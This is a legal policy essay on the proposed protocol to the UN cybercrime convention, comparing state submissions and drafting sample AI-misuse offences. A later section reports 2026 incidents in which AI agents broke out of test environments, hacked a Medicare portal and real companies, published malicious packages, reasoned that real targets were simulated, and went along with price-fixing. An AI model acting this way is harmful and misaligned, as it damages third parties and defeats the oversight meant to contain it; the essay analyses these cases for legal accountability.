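In August 2024 Russia complained that the shorter list left out "the most dangerous types of crimes" committed through computers, above all terrorist and extremist ones (Russian Federation, 2024). In the resolution adopting the convention, the General Assembly also gave the negotiating committee a mandate to draft a protocol "addressing, inter alia, additional criminal offences as appropriate", according to UNODC's website.

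The first session is due to run from 18 to 29 January 2027 in Vienna, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission* (2026). A second will follow in New York in 2028. The committee has had trouble with its other task, writing rules of procedure for the members' future meetings. Tennant, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, describes a deadlock over the role of non-state organizations.

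Even if negotiators agree on a text, states cannot adopt it soon. Antipov explains that the convention must have at least 60 members before they can consider adopting a protocol. It needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and has three so far. A new AI offence in the protocol would therefore probably not bind any state for years.

States have sent the committee very different proposals. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, compare many of them, and Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* covers the early ones:

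| Submission | Position |
|---|---|
| Russia, June 2026 | A full draft covering terrorism, extremism, public disorder, trafficking, personal data and criminal use of AI, with a catch-all clause |
| China, August 2026 | Offences on terrorism, extortion, gambling, copyright and similar rights, and false information spread with AI; liability for service providers |
| Brazil, June 2026 | Supports the talks and raises online violence against women and children, but warns against offences without enough international agreement |
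| Nigeria and Ecuador | Support the talks but favour a limited scope and safeguards |
| United States | Talks are premature; first decide whether states need a protocol |
| EU, September 2026 | First gather evidence of gaps; any new offence must be clear, narrow and specific to cybercrime |
| United Kingdom, September 2026 | Show that the convention is insufficient and that other treaties leave a real gap |
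| Norway, September 2026 | No new offence if technology does not materially change the crime, or if existing treaties cover it |
| New Zealand, September 2026 | A new technology or threat does not justify new treaty duties by itself |

The American objection is reasonable, since no state has yet used the convention and experience might show that some of its articles already work for AI. The 60-member rule makes early talks less risky than they seem. But negotiators may settle the wording long before adoption, and it could then be hard to change.

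### The Russian and Chinese proposals on AI

Grigory Lukyantsev, a Russian foreign ministry official, described the planned offences at a meeting in November 2026. The report from a Russian legal news agency, РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), gives the AI offence as "the use of artificial intelligence technologies for unlawful purposes" (in translation). Anjum and Abdalla summarize the other proposals. On these accounts, their main elements are:

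| Proposal | Conduct | Circumstance or result | Mental element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: criminal use of AI | Using AI | None given | An unlawful purpose |
| Russia: catch-all clause | Any other unlawful act through a computer system | Substantial harm | Intention |
| China: false information | Spreading information with AI | The information is false | Intention |
| China: service providers | Supplying advertising, technical support or payment services | Someone uses the service for crime | Knew or should have known |

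Unless the Russian article contains further elements, its meaning depends almost entirely on the word "unlawful". Someone who asks a chatbot to help plan a bank robbery would commit the offence, and so would a student who asks it for an insulting poem about the president in a country where such insults are illegal. The offence would therefore vary with each member's laws. It might even cover conduct that is unlawful but not criminal, since Meduza reports that Russia's 2017 draft extended to administrative offences.

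Sergei Plokhov of the Russian prosecutor general's office wants the protocol to define "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence technologies", according to РАПСИ's *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026). These definitions could help a court decide whether a spelling checker counts as AI, but not which purposes are unlawful. Italy avoided this problem by tying its heavier sentences for AI use to existing crimes.

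Lukyantsev also warned that people could influence chatbots' answers to promote convenient interpretations of events and steer public opinion. If a government had banned describing a war as an invasion, and exiles from that country published articles so that chatbots would describe it that way, the government could call their purpose unlawful. In Just Security, Alexander Seger, a former secretary of the Budapest Convention's committee, traces the treaty project to Russian policies on "information security" that date from 2000, which suggests that this concern is much older than chatbots.

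The catch-all clause would undo much of the benefit of a list. Most crimes now leave some trace on a phone or computer, so requiring a computer system excludes few of them. The "substantial harm" requirement sets some limit, but each state would decide what counts. The clause is in effect a general definition of cybercrime, and a government could use it to bring in any offence that the other negotiators had refused to add to the list.

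China's false information offence looks more specific because it names a tool and a type of content, but proving that someone used AI is easier than settling what counts as "false". A woman who shares an AI-made picture of a flooded street because she believes it is real has spread it intentionally, so her guilt depends on whether the article requires her to know that it is false. A satirical video is also false in a sense. The American offence on sexual deepfakes requires much more than a false image.

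China had already proposed an offence of disseminating false information during the talks on the main treaty, as The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’* reported. States turned the idea down, and the final list did not include it. The new version adds AI but does not clarify the disputed word.

The liability of service providers has a different weakness. Article 11 requires intent, but China's test could also cover a company that merely "should have known". If a payment firm handled subscriptions for a voice-cloning service that scammers used, a court might decide that two complaints should have alerted the firm, or it might require two hundred. Firms would therefore have a reason to monitor customers closely or drop anyone who looked risky. The UK's nudification offence also uses an objective test, but it applies to one kind of tool with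 few lawful uses, while China's would apply to ordinary services.

Russia may also want the protocol to do more than add offences. According to a 2025 government paper on the website of the Russian Embassy in Bangladesh, the protocol was expected to contain only additional offences. But the proposals accompanying the 2026 draft would also extend electronic surveillance and online undercover operations, according to Anjum and Abdalla.

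### Applying the tests of need

The EU, UK, Norwegian and New Zealand submissions all put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an offence. Anjum and Abdalla agree with this approach, arguing that a harm can be serious without needing a new international crime. The tests give fairly clear results for some kinds of AI misuse:

| Conduct | Existing coverage | Case for a new offence |
|---|---|---|
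| Fraud with a cloned voice | Article 13 | Weak |
| Hacking with an AI model | Articles 7 to 10 | Weak |
| AI-made child abuse images | Article 14 and two Council of Europe conventions, with opt-outs | Weak |
| Sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult | Article 16, but doubtful | Strong |
| Selling a model tuned to make child abuse images | Outside article 11; perhaps liability as an accomplice | Fairly strong |
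| Spreading false political content with AI | No listed offence | Weak, because the offence is hard to define narrowly |

AI has clearly changed the scale of voice-cloning fraud, so the crime might meet the first part of Norway's test, but it fails the second because an existing treaty already covers it. Sexual deepfakes have a stronger case on both parts, because AI lets someone make a sexual image of a person who never posed for one, and the wording of article 16 may not cover such an image. States could remove the doubt by adding a sentence on generated images to the article.

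The opt-outs on child abuse material are harder to judge. A state that limits article 14 to material showing existing children leaves a gap in practice, because material showing invented children isn't covered. But the state has chosen that gap, perhaps for constitutional reasons, and would presumably make the same choice about a protocol.

Researchers can help provide the evidence the EU demands. Marotta and Madnick (2025), in *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, assess whether the convention is adequate by analysing more than 70 documented incidents from 2023 to 2025. Such case studies could show which article would have applied to each incident, and whether police lacked an applicable offence or only lacked help from abroad, which a new offence would not provide.

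The tests also favour inaction. A state that opposes a new offence can always ask for more evidence, and governments that wait for it may act only after serious harm, as they often did with the sectoral conventions. The UK's second question also puts some states at a disadvantage. The Budapest Convention may leave no gap for its 82 members, but a country outside it still can't rely on a partner's legal duty to help, so a UN offence that duplicates a Budapest one could still be useful to that country.

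### How precise each item has to be

Listing offences one by one let negotiators reject vague ones individually, and in 2024 they rejected most of them, but a list does not make the offences on it precise. Article 13 requires an interference or deception, a loss and a dishonest intent to gain, so Russian and Brazilian judges would probably look for much the same things. Under an article on "extremism", they would first have to decide which political ideas are extreme. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*, from a civil society project on digital policy, predicts that such offences will cause disputes over free expression and political misuse because national definitions of extremism and unlawful speech differ widely.

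The dispute over a general definition therefore returns whenever a listed offence uses a general term. States can still adopt the other offences on the list, which the draft comprehensive convention does not allow. But they may also trade offences, for example by accepting one on false information in return for one on sexual deepfakes. Brazil's condition of sufficient international agreement partly protects against this, if states apply it to each offence separately.

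Once an offence is on the list, someone has to watch how governments use it. Some proposed rules for the members' meetings would make this harder by restricting references to the situation in particular countries. *GNI Submission to the European Union's call for evidence*, from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, opposes any such prohibition. Under such a ban, an observer could tell the members that a vague AI offence was open to abuse, but could not name a government that was using it to jail journalists.

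## What would an AI misuse convention on this model say?

Most of an AI misuse convention could come from existing treaties, whose clauses on custody, extradition and evidence change little from one subject to the next. The offence articles would be harder to write, because the same AI system can help both a vaccine researcher and a weapon maker. Earlier treaties handle dual use in two ways. Under the 2005 protocol on ships, moving ordinary equipment or software is a crime only if the person intends it for a weapon, while the Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is for a permitted purpose.

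### How earlier treaties handled dual use

The maritime protocol, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Protocol to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (2005), makes it an offence to transport certain cargo by ship. What the prosecutor has to prove about the accused's state of mind depends on the cargo:

| Cargo | Mental element |
|---|---|
| Explosive or radioactive material | Knowing that someone intends to cause or threaten death, serious injury or damage with it, to intimidate a population or compel a government or international organization |
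| A biological, chemical or nuclear weapon | Knowing that it is such a weapon |
| Nuclear material, or equipment specially made for processing it | Knowing that it is for a nuclear explosive or for nuclear work outside international safeguards |
| Equipment, materials, "software or related technology" that contributes significantly to such a weapon | Intending that someone use it for that purpose |

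Knowingly shipping a finished weapon can be enough for an offence, because hardly anyone has an innocent reason to do it. Software has many innocent uses, so the drafters required intention. They also defined "transport" as initiating, arranging or controlling the movement, which should protect a sailor who only loads the crate.

The offence covers software only when it is carried on board a ship, so an engineer who emails a program does not commit it, even though sending the same program by sea on a disk could. An AI convention would need to cover remote access, since most users never receive a copy of the model.

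The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Its definition, on the website of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), covers all toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". It exempts those meant for permitted purposes, including industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons, if the types and quantities fit the purpose. The treaty's lists of chemicals are used for inspections. According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, any chemical intended as a weapon is banned whether or not it is listed. The ban would therefore apply to a new poison designed with AI without any amendment to the treaty.

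The treaty binds states, which then have to make the ban part of their criminal law. Kiribati's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2006*, for example, contains a chemical weapons offence and defines the permitted purposes.

A ban with exceptions would work badly for AI systems themselves. A court can compare a laboratory's stock of a chemical with what its research needs, but a language model has no quantity to check, and its purpose can change with each request. Every ordinary user would also need an exception. It makes more sense to define the weapon by its purpose, as chemical weapons law does, and the misuse of AI by the person's knowledge or intention, as the maritime protocol does for software.

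### Using AI to help develop a biological weapon

The two sample articles here are illustrations, and no state has proposed them. The first could read:

1. A person commits an offence by unlawfully and intentionally using an AI system to help design, make or deliver a biological weapon, knowing that the help is for that purpose.
2. "Biological weapon" has the same meaning as in the 2005 maritime protocol.
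3. A person also commits an offence by attempting this, or by intentionally helping someone else to do it.
4. This article does not apply to work for medical, protective or other peaceful purposes, including tests of an AI system's safeguards.

A person would commit the offence by using the system, even if no weapon results. The borrowed definition of a biological weapon covers biological agents and toxins whose type and amount have no justification for medical, protective or other peaceful work, as well as equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. Like the chemical definition, it can cover agents that do not yet exist.

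The mental element is knowledge, so a technician who uses an AI program to analyse data for her employer, unaware that he is planning a weapon, is not guilty. If she suspects the truth and carefully avoids asking, her guilt depends on the country, because some courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge and others may not.

Attempt is the hardest part of such a convention. A man who asks a model for help making a weapon, and is refused, has committed an attempt if he meant to make the weapon, but a teenager who types the same words out of curiosity has not. Prosecutors could not tell the two apart from the message alone, so they would need other evidence, such as purchases or letters to accomplices. The maritime protocol does not extend attempt to the transport offences, although it does cover accomplices to them. The case for punishing attempts is stronger for AI misuse, because many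 people could die if the authorities waited for the man to find help elsewhere.

Someone who lends the man an account, knowing what he wants it for, is liable for helping him. The company that runs the model is liable only if someone there knows of the plan and intentionally assists it. The maritime protocol, like the bombings convention, also punishes knowing contributions to a group's crime. If an AI convention copied that clause, a manager who deliberately kept the group's account open after staff reported the plan could be guilty.

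Paragraph 4 protects a vaccine researcher, and a tester who asks for dangerous help only to see whether the model refuses. Neither is developing a weapon, so paragraph 1 should not apply to them anyway, but an express exemption gives them something to cite early in an investigation. The tester does not need the company's permission, so independent researchers can rely on the exemption too. Someone who invents a research project as a cover would still be liable.

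Existing law bans most of this conduct. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing such weapons and requires them to prevent others from doing so on their territory. Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to prohibit private groups from making them, trying to make them or helping others do so. Neither text requires states to extradite or prosecute suspects. The bombings convention does, but early design work may not qualify as an attempted attack under it. The sample article would mainly add a firm duty for the state where a suspect is found to extradite or prosecute them.

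### Supplying an AI tool for attacks on essential services

The second article could read:

1. A person commits an offence by supplying an AI system, or access to one, without right and with the intention that someone use it to seriously disrupt an essential service.
2. "Essential service" means the supply of electricity, water, health care or emergency communications to the public.
3. A person also commits an offence by intentionally helping someone else to supply the system. States may also punish attempts.
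4. This article does not apply to supplying a system for research, or for authorized testing or protection of a service.

The sample article criminalises the supply itself, so the offence is complete even if the police stop the attack. The UN cybercrime convention's article on misuse of devices is similar, but covers only programs designed or adapted primarily for hacking and related crimes. The sample article has no such condition, so intention is the main thing separating a criminal from an ordinary supplier.

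A dealer might sell access to an unmodified model to a gang that has told him it will shut down a hospital's computers. He is guilty if he wants the attack, but if he wants only the money and does not care what the gang does, a defence lawyer could argue that he never intended the disruption. The financing convention avoids this argument by accepting either intention or knowledge. Adding "or knowing that the recipient plans to do so" to paragraph 1 would cover the dealer. It would also cover a company that kept serving a customer after learning of a specific plan. It would not cover a company that merely should have noticed, which is the standard Anjum and Abdalla report in China's proposal.

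The sample lets each state decide whether to criminalise attempts, as the cybercrime convention does for its own offences. Supplying the tool is already one step removed from the attack, and attempting to supply it is another. If the police arrest the dealer while he is negotiating a price, only some member states could convict him.

If a water company hires a firm to test its defences, that firm and its software supplier are clearly exempt. A researcher who publishes a tool for defenders, without intending any attack, is not liable either, even if criminals later download it. Prosecutors might dislike this result, but making the researcher liable for foreseeable misuse would also threaten the developers of most general-purpose models.

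Existing treaties already cover much of this too. The cybercrime convention (in the Council of the European Union's copy) requires states to punish anyone who seriously hinders a computer system or intentionally helps someone do so. Article 21 lets states increase sentences when the crime affects "critical information infrastructures". The main gap is liability for the dealer who supplies the gang with a model. If the police arrest the gang before it attempts anything, there may be no attack for the dealer to have assisted, and the article on devices does not clearly apply to a model designed for ordinary work.

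### When AI should be part of the offence

Both sample articles require the prosecutor to prove that the tool was an AI system. This is probably a mistake for the biological weapon offence. Someone who prepares the same weapon from textbooks is just as dangerous but would not commit the offence. Someone who used AI could argue that the program was only a search engine, or that its answer did not help. If they ran an open model on their own computer and wiped the disk, proving that they used it might be impossible, even with strong evidence of the weapon.

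Drafters could solve these problems by deleting the reference to AI and punishing anyone who knowingly helps develop a biological weapon "by any means". Chat records would then be evidence of what the accused knew, and the case would not fail without them. Chemical weapons law already applies regardless of how a weapon is produced. Anjum and Abdalla similarly argue that using AI to commit a cybercrime does not by itself make the act a new category of crime.

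Norway's test of whether technology materially changes an act's nature, scale or impact helps to identify the exceptions. A change in scale is usually a weaker reason for a new offence. If AI lets one swindler deceive 20,000 people instead of 20, each deception is still fraud, and a judge can take the number of victims into account when sentencing. Scale matters more when the existing offence was written for small harms, for instance if its maximum penalty is a fine.

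A change in the nature of a crime is a better reason for a new offence. Sexual deepfakes are an example, because older offences may not cover them, and general-purpose models may be another. The design of a traditional hacking program often reveals its purpose, so lawmakers could write an offence around the design. A general-purpose model can provide similar help, although nothing in its design points to crime. A laptop is also general-purpose, but its buyer still needs the skill to attack a hospital with it, and a capable model can supply much of that skill.

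For this reason, the case for mentioning AI is stronger in the supply offence than in the weapon offence. Even so, the supply offence could cover "a program or service, including an AI system", so that the prosecutor would not have to prove which kind of software the dealer sold.

### One attack, four states

Suppose a man in Argentina rents an AI agent from a Canadian company, hides his purpose, and uses it to shut down the computers of a public hospital in Kenya. The agent runs on a server in Finland, and all four countries have joined the UN cybercrime convention without reservations. In fact, none has yet done so, although Propp lists Canada among the signatories, and the convention is not in force.

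| State | Connection | Jurisdiction | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | User | Yes, because he acted there | His computer and payment records |
| Canada | Provider | Probably none | Account details and his instructions to the agent |
| Finland | Server | Arguable, because the agent ran there | Stored files and records of network traffic |
| Kenya | Victim | Probably yes, because the hospital's systems failed there | Hospital logs and witnesses |

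Article 22 requires each state to establish jurisdiction over crimes committed on its territory, but does not specify whether a crime is committed where the offender is, where the server is or where the harm occurs. Kenya has a second possible basis for jurisdiction because the hospital is public and states may also claim jurisdiction over crimes against themselves. If several countries investigate, they must consult one another where appropriate. They must also consider transferring the case to a single country when that would serve justice.

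Kenya has the strongest reason to prosecute but needs records from the company in Canada. Under article 27, Canada must be able to order "a person in its territory" to produce data in that person's possession or control. That should cover the company even if it stores the records in Finland. Kenya would request them through the convention's rules on legal assistance, or Canada could send them without a request.

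A direct order from Kenya would be quicker. Under Article 27, states must also be able to order service providers that offer services on their territory to hand over a subscriber's name and billing details. But the convention defines a service provider as an entity that lets users communicate through a computer system, or that processes data for such a service or its users. It is unclear whether giving instructions to an AI agent counts as communicating. An AI convention could settle this by naming AI providers in the definition.

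The maritime protocol's rule on boarding ships might help with urgent requests. A state needs permission from the country where a foreign ship is registered before boarding it on the high seas, but that country can agree in advance that others may board if it does not respond within four hours. Members of an AI convention could similarly agree that, if their authorities failed to answer in time, a foreign investigator could ask a company directly to preserve its records. Disclosing the records would still require the usual procedure.

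If Kenya asks Argentina to extradite the man and Argentina refuses solely because he is its citizen, Argentina must submit the case to its own prosecutors if Kenya requests it. If he instead flees to Canada, where he is a foreigner, and Canada refuses to extradite him because of prison conditions in Kenya, the cybercrime convention would not oblige Canada to prosecute, and Canadian courts might have no jurisdiction. The maritime protocol requires a state to give its courts jurisdiction whenever it does not extradite a suspect to another member with jurisdiction, whatever the reason. An AI convention on the sectoral model would copy that rule and add the duty to submit the case to prosecutors.

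If Argentina ignored its duty, Kenya could seek arbitration and then go to the International Court of Justice, provided neither had opted out. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* points out that a state that opts out also cannot sue others, which gives states some reason not to opt out.

If the man had run an open model on his own computer, there would have been no provider or rented server, and the investigation would have depended on the hospital's logs and whatever remained on his machine. A convention could not have recovered his conversations with the model, because no company would have held them.

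### Separate treaties, protocols or an annex

States could put such offences into separate treaties, into protocols to a framework treaty, or into an annex that members can extend. The three differ mainly in what states have to negotiate each time:

| Form | Work for each new offence | Main source of delay | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate treaty | A full text, though much of it copied | Negotiation and a new round of ratifications | States that join that treaty |
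| Framework with protocols | An offence and any special clauses | The framework has to come first, then the protocol needs its own ratifications | Framework members that also join the protocol |
| Extendable annex | A new entry | The period for objections, then acceptance by members | Members that accept the entry |

A separate treaty lets willing states start immediately, but they may wait years for enough others to join. The maritime protocol amended an older convention and still needed its own ratifications. States adopted it in October 2005, and it took effect in July 2010, according to i-law's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*. Luxembourg's parliament received a bill on the 2005 maritime protocols twenty years after their adoption (Chambre des Députés, 2025).

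States that join the same convention may accept different duties. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol of 2005 to the Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* records that France interprets attempt and complicity according to its own criminal law. France also reserved the right not to punish certain people who help a fugitive escape by ship. A member of an AI convention could make similar reservations about research or assistance.

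States can add to a framework treaty without renegotiating its clauses on extradition and evidence. The Budapest Convention has worked partly in this way. It opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect in July 2004, and its first protocol added racist and xenophobic offences, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. But members can be slow to ratify additions. A second protocol, on electronic evidence, opened in May 2022 and had 51 signatories but only two ratifications by July 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Norway becomes the 51st State to sign the Second Additional Protocol* (2025).

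The UN cybercrime convention would be slow to add AI offences because it needs 60 members before it can adopt a protocol. Members could instead amend the convention itself, but they cannot propose amendments until it has been in force for five years, which would be 2033 if it took effect in 2028. Both routes allow adoption by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, so a few opponents could not block a new offence, but it would bind only the states that accept it.

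Protocols can also leave members with few offences in common. If 100 states joined a framework and each of its two protocols had 60 members, as few as 20 states might belong to both. In the hospital case, Kenya would gain little from a protocol on supplying AI tools if the dealer lived in a country that had joined only the protocol on weapons.

An annex like the financing convention's would suit the supply offence best. The main text could make it an offence to supply an AI system intending that it be used for "an offence in the annex", and the annex could list existing treaties on bombings, nuclear terrorism and attacks on aircraft. Members could add another treaty without redefining AI or rewriting the article. This method would not cover harms that no treaty has yet defined. National parliaments would often still have to change their criminal law to satisfy the principle of legality.

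The biological weapon offence is a better candidate for a separate treaty. Most states have already accepted the underlying ban, and they could negotiate a duty to extradite or prosecute without waiting for the cybercrime convention or agreeing on any other use of AI.

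## Which AI harms would a list of crimes miss?

A convention built from offences like those in the two sample articles would cover only people who know or intend what an AI system will help to do. It would miss harm that nobody intended, most carelessness by developers, and damage that builds up from many lawful acts. It would also do little about governments. The first two gaps appeared in 2026, when AI agents belonging to the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computers during research and testing.

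### Break-ins that nobody intended

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the model had bypassed safeguards during training. OpenAI told the magazine Information Age that its models had taken "actions we did not intend", such as accessing aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports that the company discovered the break-in around 11 August and on 10 September told the agency that runs the portal.

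A person who did the same by hand would probably have committed a crime. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, told the magazine that the relevant federal offence would be unauthorized access to restricted data, but that AI agents are "a poor fit" for it. An agent has no legal personality, so the law cannot treat it as having intention or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed it had the intention or knowledge. If OpenAI's account is right, its staff started a research run and never meant it to reach Medicare. The company will not face criminal penalties, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

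The Anthropic incidents are harder to classify because the company did tell its models to break into something. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill, a model has to enter a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions said that the model was in a simulation with no internet access. In fact, a mistake in setting up the exercises had left the connection open. Anthropic found four incidents, all in exercises from the same outside partner:

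| Model | What it did | What its written reasoning said about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of its data | The company was real but part of the exercise |
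| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Everything was simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The target was simulated, then real, at which point the model stopped |

The UN cybercrime convention's offence of illegal access requires a person to enter a system intentionally and without right. Anthropic's staff intended a break-in, but only into a machine they had the right to attack. They were in much the same position as a locksmith who sends an apprentice to practise on a training house but writes down the wrong address. The locksmith has not intended a burglary, and the staff probably lacked the mental element that illegal access requires.

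The models' written reasoning cannot supply the state of mind that a crime usually requires. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. If a human hacker had written this, prosecutors could have used it as evidence of recklessness. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure because the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, saying it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote.

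The developer's researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A law that required a mental element for AI systems themselves would therefore require courts to determine a model's state of mind, which the developer could not do even with full access to the model.

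Drafters could close part of this gap by accepting recklessness, meaning that a person knows of a serious risk and unreasonably takes it. In another OpenAI incident, models escaped a sealed test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The commentary *capability is not culpability* argues that "the culpability belongs to whoever wrote the prompt", and complains that OpenAI has kept the prompt private. That prompt would be important evidence in an investigation into recklessness.

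Recklessness would still be hard to prove against staff who believed a test was isolated from the internet. The charge fits better when testers choose to give a model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorized actions online. Recklessness should also become easier to prove over time, since no developer can now plausibly claim not to have heard of an agent leaving a test environment.

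### Careless developers and Australia's proposed offence

Anthropic said that it and its partner company, Irregular, could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the tests in real time and reviewing the records more thoroughly. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that prevention in OpenAI's case could be as simple as "disconnecting the computer it is running on from the internet". Neglecting such precautions is not a crime under the UN cybercrime convention, because all its offences require intention.

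Australia may make it a crime for AI developers to fail to prevent harm by their models. On 10 November 2026, the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare break-in and accepted them all. Under one recommendation, officials would consider two changes to the criminal law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026): criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops an AI model which "engages in harmful conduct", if the company does not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government has committed only to studying these options.

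Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer, says no Australian offence now covers AI that causes harm "without human intent or negligence". But he questions whether criminal law can hold companies to account for AI behaviour that may be unpredictable (Taylor, 2026, *Humans or robots?*).

The idea comes from bribery law. Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win it business. Nobody has to prove that the directors knew. The company can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The two offences compare as follows:

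| | UK bribery offence | Australian proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A bribe | "Harmful conduct" by an AI model |
| Who causes the harm | A person working for the company | A model that the company developed |
| Who must have intended it | The person who paid the bribe | Nobody, on the published wording |
| What protects the company | Proof of adequate procedures | Reasonable steps |

葉 (2026), in *澳洲擬祭刑責防範 AI 危害 未設防線恐涉犯罪*, points out that the Australian version goes further because it does not depend on an existing crime. 葉 also expects that companies will have to prove they took precautions, as they do under the British law, although the recommendation does not specify this.

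The proposal's weakest point is that it doesn't name an underlying crime. The British offence requires a bribe, which the same act defines, whereas "harmful conduct" could mean breaking into a hospital or giving bad tax advice. It might even cover a fraudster who uses a company's model to write scam messages. The British offence would not cover a comparable case, because the briber has to be working for the company and trying to benefit it, and the fraudster is only a customer.

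The drafters could borrow from California, whose definition of catastrophic risk refers to existing crimes such as theft. They could limit the Australian offence to cases where a model, without a user's direction, does something that would be a listed crime if a person did it. The offence would then cover breaking into the Medicare portal but not giving bad tax advice. It would be act-specific, without the usual requirement of intention.

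Even then, the trial would depend on what counts as reasonable. If such a law had applied to the Mythos 5 incident, a prosecutor could have cited Anthropic's list of missed precautions. The defence could have answered that an outside specialist built the exercise and that neither company knew of the open connection. Michael Duffy, a law professor at Monash University, expects it to be hard to prove fault and to work out whether a harm was foreseeable, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

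Companies might also stop publishing such lists. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records, and the first two victims it reached had not noticed anything. A company that expects prosecution has less reason to search. The Australian review also recommends considering compulsory incident reporting and exploring legal protection for companies that disclose incidents, apparently in anticipation of this problem.

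Australian experts disagree about how much the criminal offence would add. Ed Santow, a professor at the University of Technology Sydney, thinks civil penalties would be more useful. He compares this approach to workplace safety law, under which an unreasonable employer faces a civil penalty and a reckless one can face criminal charges. Walsh wants the people in charge to be criminally liable because AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", Bot Mutiny reports. Santow's approach suits the Anthropic tests, where the companies made a mistake and then reported it. Walsh's argument is stronger for a company that has already had such an incident and changed nothing. The government also has reason to be cautious because it does not want to discourage investment, according to The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026).

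If Australia creates the proposed offence, it would be the first country to do so. It could fine a foreign company that does business in Australia, but double criminality would probably block the extradition of an executive.

### Lawful acts that add up

Suppose every petrol station in a city buys software that sets its prices. Each owner wants only to earn more, and none talks to the others. In computer simulations, Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that pricing algorithms learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating. If that happened here and a million drivers each paid an extra five dollars a month, they would lose $60 million in a year. The romance scam gang in the earlier example took the same amount, but the police had someone to arrest in that case. Competition law mostly punishes agreements between rivals, which these owners never made.

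A list of crimes misses the harm that shops' pricing software can do across a market, and it probably should. No single owner deserves a conviction, and a ban on the software would punish shops that use it to sell bread cheaply at closing time. A competition authority can investigate the whole market and may be able to change its rules without finding anyone guilty. A general definition of dangerous AI would also miss the harm, because a pricing program needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power that laws such as the EU's AI Act set as a threshold.

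The answer may change once companies let agents negotiate for them. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 went along with price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. If the agents of two real companies settled on a price by exchanging messages, a court might well find an agreement, and the question would again be whether any human intended it.

### When a government is responsible

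Criminal treaties work badly when a government is behind the crime, as the Lockerbie case showed. An intelligence officer who used an AI agent to shut down a foreign hospital might be guilty under the victim country's law. But the officer's own government would be very unlikely to hand them over, and foreign courts often treat officials as immune for what they do on duty. Australia's proposed offence would not help either, because it concerns companies that develop models. It would probably not apply to a public body that tests models, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5.

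Aviation law deals with this problem by placing duties on states. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The next year the members of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, agreed to add an article requiring states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. In May 2025 the council of ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, found that Russia had breached its obligations in the destruction of flight MH17. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. That court had earlier excluded the missile from Ukraine's case under the financing convention, so the rule for states covered an act that the criminal treaty did not cover.

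States could promise not to use AI agents against hospitals or water supplies. International law already forbids some of these attacks, and a new promise would be no easier to enforce than existing law. A law with a general definition of dangerous AI would add little, since governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from such laws.

### Airport security and its equivalent for AI

States have used security standards as well as criminal treaties to protect aircraft. In 1974, four years after states adopted the hijacking convention, ICAO's council added security standards for civil aviation to the Chicago Convention as Annex 17. Each state must have a national security programme and put an authority in charge of it. Airports and airlines need their own written programmes, and passengers and their cabin bags must be screened before boarding. The metal detectors that American airports installed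 in 1973 were a national measure of this kind.

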